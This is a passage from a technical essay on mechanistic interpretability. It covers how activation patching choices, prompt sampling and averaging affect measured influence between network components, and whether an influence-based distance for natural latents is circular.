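They call the result a parasite feature, and they prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They found one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. A more worrying case came from two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers had good reason to look for a variable that represents the carried one. The same kind of map found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to contain this variable. But deleting the subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depends on it, although self-repair could hide some of the damage. The geometry is further evidence that this was a parasite feature. The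 direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the two could be aligned.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under corresponding interventions, the agreement may not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. The safest components for measuring distances are therefore those that the architecture defines, or features that the researcher fixed before measuring any influence between them.

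### Zero, the mean, or another input's value

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on half of all prompts and 6 on the rest, and a later component adds this output to its own. Setting the neuron's output to zero changes the later component's output by 5.5 on average. Replacing it with its mean, or with its value on a random other prompt, causes an average change of 0.5. Zeroing has 11 times the effect of the other two methods, a difference of 2.4 on the logarithmic scale, because it also removes the constant part of the signal, which carries no information about the prompt.

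Inserting the mean can also have a different effect from inserting a resampled value. For example, a later component might activate only for values between 5.3 and 5.7, which never occur on ordinary runs. Resampling leaves it inactive, but inserting the mean, 5.5, activates it every time.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compares several settings for finding circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows the results on the year task mentioned earlier. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The number of shared edges is calculated from the reported sizes and overlaps.

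| Replacement value | Estimate of each effect | Combined across prompts by | Edges | Shared with first circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Integrated gradients over inputs | Sum | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| Mean at each position | Integrated gradients over inputs | Sum | 33 | 14 | 0.41 |
| Corrupted prompt | Integrated gradients over inputs | Sum | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted prompt | Integrated gradients over inputs | Median | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |
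| Corrupted prompt | Integrated gradients over activations | Sum | 17 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Corrupted prompt | Attribution patching | Sum | 23 | 15 | 0.20 |

Switching from the mean to values from a corrupted prompt removed 12 edges and added none, so the two methods agreed on the most important connections. Taking a separate mean at each position had a much larger effect. The choice of gradient estimate mattered even more, since integrating over activations instead of inputs left at most four edges in common. Five of the six circuits have nearly the same error, so the error is little help in choosing among them.

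The size of the change also matters. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The components selected depended on the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of around 0.2. A component's distance from the output may therefore differ for small and large disturbances, as it did for the saturating function used earlier to test attribution patching.

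### Activations the network never produces

Patching can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. If two neurons' joint values fill a circle of radius $r$, taking one value from each of two inputs can give a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. The same problem arises for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. They also found that three common methods, applied to trained models, all produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another.

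Replacing a whole attention head's output with its output on another prompt keeps that output realistic, but its combination with the network's other activations may not be. In the earlier example of gates with copied inputs, patching created the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in ordinary runs. Noising and denoising differed only because of these pairs.

An unnatural activation is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to an activation $h$ doesn't change the output of the weight matrix $W$, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation, but they stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that leaves the final answer intact may still alter an intermediate layer, and a researcher who uses that layer as the readout would record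 an influence that never occurs in normal operation.

Harm can also go unnoticed because the experiment appears to succeed. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with three hidden units, whose sum is positive for inputs of class A and zero for class B. The third unit outputs zero on every natural input. They add the average difference between the classes to each of two class B activations. Both sums become positive, as one would expect if this difference represented the class, but one of them comes entirely from the third unit, so the patch has produced the right answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

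In a synthetic task, training alignment maps to keep altered activations close to natural ones with the same variable values lowered the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. Maps that produced more natural activations during training also tended to transfer better to new classes. However, a patch that keeps activations close to the natural distribution may still activate an otherwise unused route.

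### Near for one task, far for another

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and one component stores whether to carry the one. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. Patching in a carry of 0 from a prompt such as 18 + 11 changes the answer to 81. The component is near the tens digit of the answer but infinitely far from the ones digit, which doesn't change.

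The choice of prompts can have the same effect even if the readout stays the same. If every prompt is a sum like 12 + 31 or 21 + 14, the carry is always 0, so swapping its value between prompts changes nothing, and the component again appears infinitely far from the tens digit. A distance measured on one task can therefore mislead someone studying another, even if both tasks use the same components.

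A patch can have almost no effect in one context and change the network's answer in another, as Grant and colleagues show by extending their circuit. They add a context value that, below 1, never leads to class C in ordinary runs. With the patched activation, the network still answers A while the context value is below 0.75, but switches to C between 0.75 and 1. Someone who tested only the lower range would miss the switch. Testing every possible context is infeasible, so they recommend at least checking patches in several.

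The scale of the readout usually matters less than its content, but it can matter when the intervention is large. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a digit classifier with simplified versions of it while swapping neurons' activations between images. When each neuron had a 5% to 20% chance of being swapped, three measures of disagreement gave similar fidelities, from 0.94 to 0.99. At 50%, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by whether the predicted digits matched but 0.578 by KL divergence, and the confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

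### How many prompts are enough

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean with exact patching, and often exceeded the mean with attribution patching. If the prompts are independent, averaging over 100 of them reduces the standard error for exact patching to about 5% of the mean. This changes a logarithmic distance by only about 0.05, so a single average distance is fairly easy to estimate.

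Selecting a set of edges is much less stable, because a small error can push an edge above or below the threshold. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and found a circuit for each. The average overlap between two circuits (edges in both divided by edges in either) was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Fresh datasets from the same generator gave 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling reaches 0.8. Their measure counts weak and strong edges equally, so the changing circuits could still share a stable core. But defining a neighbourhood as all components within a fixed distance would create the same problem at its boundary.

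The method of averaging also matters. If one component affects another by 1 on half of the prompts and by 0.01 on the rest, the average effect is 0.505, which gives a logarithmic distance of 0.68. Computing the distance for each prompt and then averaging gives 2.3. If the effect is zero on even one prompt, the second method gives an infinite distance, so it is usually better to average the effects first.

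Researchers often check results during an experiment and stop when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every run and guarantee that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all of the intervals contain the true average. One construction imagines a gambler who bets against a proposed average $m$. For scores $Y_t$ between 0 and 1 and bets $\lambda_t$ chosen before each score is known, the gambler's capital after $n$ runs is

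$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

If $m$ is the true average, the gambler has no expected profit, and the chance that the initial capital ever grows 20-fold is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ for which the capital has grown 20-fold.

Asiaee tested this on circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, measuring how much of the clean behaviour returned after denoising a circuit's heads. Denoising a 13-head circuit restored an estimated 97.2%. The betting method needed 102 runs to certify that the true average was at least 90%, while a simpler bound that ignores the observed variance needed 1,875. For a threshold of 95%, the betting method needed 357 runs for this circuit and 840 for one with three heads.

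A researcher choosing distant components needs to show that the average influence between them is small. Suppose influence is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researcher tests 299 random prompts, a number fixed in advance, and sees no effect on any of them. The average influence is then below 0.01 with 95% confidence, so the distance is at least 4.6. No finite sample can establish an infinite distance. To make the same claim for all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small at once, the researcher could divide the permitted 5% error among the pairs, and would then need 1,218 prompts without an effect for each pair. This is a modest increase for so many pairs, but a small average doesn't rule out a strong influence on rare prompts. Asiaee's method also lets researchers sample suspected failures more often, which helps to find such prompts, and correct for this with weights so that the average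 isn't biased.

A certificate applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. In the digit classifier, a simplified model that kept the 256 most variable neurons had a fidelity of 0.990 when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.689 when the chance was 50%. Asiaee notes that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but cannot establish that the quantity captures the mechanism of interest.

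### What averaging can and cannot settle

Researchers can average over prompts if they say which population the prompts come from. They can also average over replacement values drawn from that population, because each draw is a sample of the same quantity. An average across zeroing, mean replacement and resampling would be much harder to interpret, because each method measures the effect of removing something different. The same applies to combining small disturbances with large ones, or noising with denoising, which can rank the same heads very differently.

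Averaging influence over readouts hides the differences between them. In the addition example, the carry has an influence of 1 on the tens digit and 0 on the ones digit, and the average of 0.5 describes neither. The largest influence on any relevant readout is a better measure for someone who needs components that are far apart for every purpose.

Averaging over possible components does not remove the need to choose them. If the squared influence between two layers is averaged over all rotations of each layer, every pair of directions gets the same value, because each direction takes every orientation equally often. The average can still show how strongly the two layers are connected, but not which directions within them are near or far. A distance between components therefore has to be reported with the components, the kind of replacement and the readout that produced it.

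## Is the definition circular?

Defining distance by influence could be circular in three ways. The definition might make the theory's main claim true by definition, it might depend on the natural latents it is supposed to help find, and it might explain causal influence in terms of interventions, which are themselves causes.

### When "far" means that little gets through

According to the theory, only a small summary of one part of a system reaches the parts far away from it. The charge of triviality is that an influence-based distance makes this true of every network:

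1. Two parts are far apart if changing one has little effect on the other.
2. One part can contain information about another only if one of them affects the other.
3. Parts that are far apart therefore share little information, whatever the network does.

If the argument were sound, no experiment could count against the theory. The argument's second premise is false in general, because two parts can share information through a common cause, as the counts of ducks and shadows do. But the premise is true of a network's input and a late layer, because any information the late layer has about the input must come from the input's effects.

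The best reply to the charge of circularity is to define distance by direct effects over a single step, count the steps between two parts, and only then measure how much information survives. Suppose layer 0 of a network holds ten independent fair bits. Each layer passes its bits to the next, copying one exactly and flipping each of the other nine with probability 0.1. A layer directly affects only the next one, so layers 0 and 20 are 20 steps apart.

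Each step multiplies a noisy bit's correlation with its original value by $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. After $n$ steps, the information that remains about that bit is

$$I_n = 1 - h\!\left(\frac{1 - 0.8^n}{2}\right) \approx \frac{0.8^{2n}}{2 \ln 2}$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and the approximation is good when $n$ is large.

| Steps | Correlation of a noisy bit with its original | Information surviving in all nine noisy bits | Information surviving in the copied bit |
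|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.78 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.075 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0009 bits | 1 bit |

The copied bit is almost exactly a natural latent between layers 0 and 20. Either layer determines it, and the mediation error is 0.0009 bits. Between layers 0 and 1, the same bit leaves 4.78 bits of shared information unexplained. Taking all ten bits of layer 0 as the latent would account for that information, but the latent would then fail the redundancy condition, because layer 1 leaves 4.22 bits of uncertainty about it.

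The one-step definition does not guarantee this outcome. If every layer copied all ten bits exactly, layers 0 and 20 would still be 20 steps apart, but all ten bits would arrive. If every layer also flipped the tenth bit with probability 0.1, almost no information about that bit would arrive. The claim that only a small summary reaches distant layers can therefore be false, so it is informative when true.

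These layers would never be far apart under a distance based on total effects. Changing the copied bit in layer 0 always changes it in layer 20, so a distance based on the strongest effect is 0 however many layers lie between. The average effect over the ten bits never falls below a tenth, so a distance based on the average stays below 2.3. Patching a single run while holding the random flips fixed is even more misleading, because changing any noisy bit at the start then always changes it at the end.

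Weighting each step by its strength causes the same problem. Each connection that copies the bit has strength 1, so its length is $-\ln 1 = 0$, and 20 such steps still have a total length of 0. Answering the charge of circularity therefore requires a plain count of steps instead of the shortest-path distance considered earlier.

Counting steps is harder in a transformer, because the residual stream lets layer 0 affect layer 20 directly, so the two could be one step apart. Treating the whole stream after each layer as one part would avoid this, but the distance would then be the number of layers, which can be counted without patching. A count that ignores weak direct effects may be more useful, since Csordás and colleagues found strong ones between only a few pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B. The researcher would have to set the threshold before seeing which effects exceed it.

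There are general reasons to expect most information to be lost over many steps. *Natural Abstractions* lists this as a separate claim about our universe and attributes it to local interactions, noise and chaos. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* adds a mathematical argument. Suppose a function is chosen at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit, and someone knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits. There are still $2^{50}$ possible inputs, about half of which give an output of 1, so the known bits provide less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. A quantity that remains predictable, like the energy of a gas, is a rare exception. But trained networks are not random functions, so researchers have to measure how much information survives in them.

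A quantity can also survive many steps without being a natural latent. In the discussion under the same post, a commenter imagines a long row of fair coins and a law of physics that turns over a random even number of them at each step. The parity of the row (whether the number of heads is odd or even) never changes. But no single coin gives any information about the parity, so redundancy over the coins fails by a full bit. Mediation also fails by a bit, because the parity and all but one of the coins together determine the last coin.

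The result is different if $X_1$ is the entire row at the start and $X_2$ is the entire row much later. Each row determines the parity, and the two rows are almost independent given the parity, so parity is a natural latent. The result therefore depends on what counts as a part, even when two states are clearly far apart.

### Choosing parts without the latents

This dependence on the parts leads to the charge of regress:

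1. Measuring influence requires components to patch.
2. Different components give different distances and different latents, as the example of two particles on a line showed.
3. The right components are those that represent meaningful variables.
4. Meaningful variables are the latents that the distance was supposed to help find.

The weak point in the circularity objection is its demand for meaningful components. The chunks of gas in the standard example are arbitrary boxes, yet temperature is a natural latent over them. A researcher only needs parts that can be told apart and replaced, such as a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers.

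Relying on the architecture stops the regress, but it can hide some latents. Suppose two heads jointly store a bit, which is 1 exactly when their outputs differ, and two later heads store the same bit in the same way. The bit is redundant over the two pairs but not over the four heads, because no single head determines it.

Merging parts is a safe way to look for such cases, because it never destroys a natural latent as long as at least two groups remain. If one part determines $\Lambda$, so does any group that contains it. The mediation error can't grow either, because dependence within a group no longer counts. For parts $X_i$ merged into groups $G_j$,

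$$\sum_j H(G_j \mid \Lambda) - H(X \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; \sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X \mid \Lambda)$$

The left-hand side is the mediation error over the groups, and the right-hand side is the mediation error over the original parts. Wentworth and Lorell proved that natural latents are unique up to labelling, so an exact natural latent over the original parts is also the natural latent for every way of merging them into two or more groups.

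This elementary result is a limited version of something Wentworth hopes is true more generally, that different choices of distant regions give roughly the same latent. If it were, the choice of parts would matter much less. But it can't be true of every grouping. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair bits, and let $a'$ and $b'$ be exact copies of them:

| Grouping | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a', b'\}$ | both bits |
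| $\{a, a', b\}$ and $\{b'\}$ | $b$ |
| $\{a, a'\}$ and $\{b, b'\}$ | a constant |

No latent is natural over the four separate variables, so the result about merging doesn't apply. Wentworth's hope concerns only regions that are at least $2T$ apart in a given graph, so it already assumes a distance. If it holds, researchers might not have to choose the regions' exact boundaries, but they would still have to choose the graph. Wentworth also describes the resulting latent as the whole collection of abstractions at one scale, which researchers would still have to divide into individual concepts.

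Another way to answer the charge of circularity is to alternate between parts and latents. A researcher starts with some parts, finds a latent, uses it to redraw the parts, and repeats until nothing changes. But different starting parts may lead to different stable results. In the four-bit example, a researcher who starts with $\{a, a'\}$ and $\{b, b'\}$ finds only a constant, which gives no reason to redraw the parts, while one who starts with $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a', b'\}$ finds both bits. Trying many starting points would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't show which result is right.

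*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows that researchers can learn high-level variables without specifying each one in advance. It proves that, under certain assumptions, causal discovery methods can recover these variables up to simple changes in how they are expressed. In a small network trained on a divisibility task, one concept had an average correlation of 0.80 with what the method learned. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts. However, the proof requires knowing the true number of variables, so researchers still need some knowledge of the variables in advance.

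Starting with the architecture's own parts, and merging them where necessary, seems the most reliable of these options. Its main drawback is that it may miss latents, which is a much smaller problem than assuming them.

### Interventions as causes

The third charge comes from an older debate in philosophy. According to interventionist theories, $X$ causes $Y$ if intervening on $X$ would change $Y$. But to intervene on $X$ is to cause a change in $X$, so the definition uses the concept it defines. A distance based on interventions might seem to have the same problem.

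The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* accepts the point and even strengthens it, because an intervention has to meet several causal conditions. It gives a version from the philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock, in which an intervention $I$ on $X$ with respect to $Y$ must satisfy four requirements:

1. $I$ alone sets the value of $X$, overriding its usual causes.
2. $I$ doesn't affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$.
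3. Nothing that causes $I$ affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
4. $I$ leaves all other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

A drug trial violates the second requirement if receiving a pill makes patients feel better regardless of what is in it. Someone who sets a barometer's dial based on the air pressure violates the third. The dial would still predict storms, even though moving it doesn't cause them.

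Woodward answers that none of these requirements refers to whether $X$ affects $Y$. A researcher can use knowledge of other causal relations, together with the observed change in $Y$, to find out whether it does. Ordinary experiments work this way, and they would be useless if researchers had to know the result before deciding whether something counted as an intervention. The theory doesn't reduce causation to anything non-causal, but the definition isn't viciously circular.

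The definition also has substantive content, since it conflicts with rival theories. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, whereas theories that require causes to transfer energy or a similar quantity imply that it cannot. The same conflict could arise in a network. If one component stops a head from erasing a signal, patching that component changes the output, even though the component supplies none of the signal.

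The circularity objection is even weaker for neural networks. A distance only has to measure causal influence, not explain what causation is. Researchers also know the network's computation graph in advance, because the code specifies which values feed into which, so they can check that overwriting one value has no effect except through that value. Running the network again on the same input keeps the other causes fixed. The experiment then measures how much the output changes, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand.

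The third requirement still needs some care when researchers average over many runs. If the replacement activations always come from prompts on the same topic as the current one, the topic influences both the replacement and the receiving component, just as air pressure influences both the dial and the storm. Drawing the second prompt at random avoids this.

Learned features are a harder case. Suppose two features correspond to directions 60 degrees apart, and later components compute each feature's value by projecting the activation onto its direction. Adding one unit along the first direction also raises the second feature's value by $\cos 60° = 0.5$. If the second feature affects $Y$, the experiment violates the fourth requirement. Whether the experiment counts as an intervention on the first feature then depends on which other features the researcher recognizes, so the definition is again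 open to the charge of regress.

### Patching to choose parts, recording to test latents

One way to keep the definition from determining its own results is to use different experiments for different purposes. Interventions would determine which parts of the network count as separate, and ordinary runs would determine whether a latent satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions over those parts. A study could proceed as follows:

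1. Choose components from the architecture and fix a threshold for weak influence.
2. Patch groups of components to find regions that barely affect each other in either direction.
3. Record these regions on new prompts, without patching, and test candidate latents.
4. Repeat the test on regions that strongly affect each other.

The comparison in the last step tests the distance itself. If natural latents were as common and as small between near regions as between distant ones, measuring influence would have added nothing.

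The patching results don't determine the outcome in advance, as the OR and AND gates showed. It might be that two regions don't influence each other at all but still share a lot of information through noisy copies of the same input, and that no latent comes close to satisfying both conditions.

However, the precaution against near-copies could make the result trivial again. If the researcher discards every pair of regions that shares more than half a bit, a constant latent would have a mediation error of at most half a bit on the remaining pairs, and no redundancy error. Because filtering alone can produce these low errors, the researcher should require a candidate to do clearly better than a constant, and should also report the results for the discarded pairs.

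The resampled latent from *Calculating natural latents via resampling* could help with the observational half. For this latent, the redundancy error is also an upper limit on the mediation error, so a small redundancy error establishes both conditions. A large error can rule out better latents only if there are at least three regions that are all far from one another. The post's numerical check used only normal distributions, which are much simpler than a language model's activations.

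Estimating these errors would be the main practical difficulty. Two heads with 64 dimensions each have $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, joint states even if the researcher rounds every number to one of two values. No dataset could cover that many states, so the researcher would have to train models to predict one variable from another. This works well for redundancy when the latent has a definite value. A predictor's expected loss on new data is never lower than the true uncertainty, so a low loss is good evidence that a region determines the latent. For mediation, a predictor that finds no remaining dependence is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a dependence that exists. The classifier test suggested for causal scrubbing has the same limitation.

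No published study appears to have carried out both halves. *Natural Abstractions* noted that, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the theory empirically, there had been no major tests. Some neural network studies combine recordings with interventions, but for other purposes.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) used recordings to measure redundancy and synergy between pairs of attention heads. Redundant information is available from either head, and synergistic information only from both together. The middle layers had the most synergistic interactions. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), removing the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing the redundant ones, and untrained networks had no such synergistic core. The recordings selected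 the heads and the interventions tested their importance, which reverses the proposed division of labour. The study did not look for a latent that satisfies the mediation condition.

An earlier study, *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped a network's units by how they respond to changes in the input and by how changes in their activations affect the output. The proposal needs both kinds of measurement, but the study used them as alternative definitions of similarity. A researcher could instead use interventions to choose groups that barely affect one another, then test for natural latents between those groups on recordings from new inputs.
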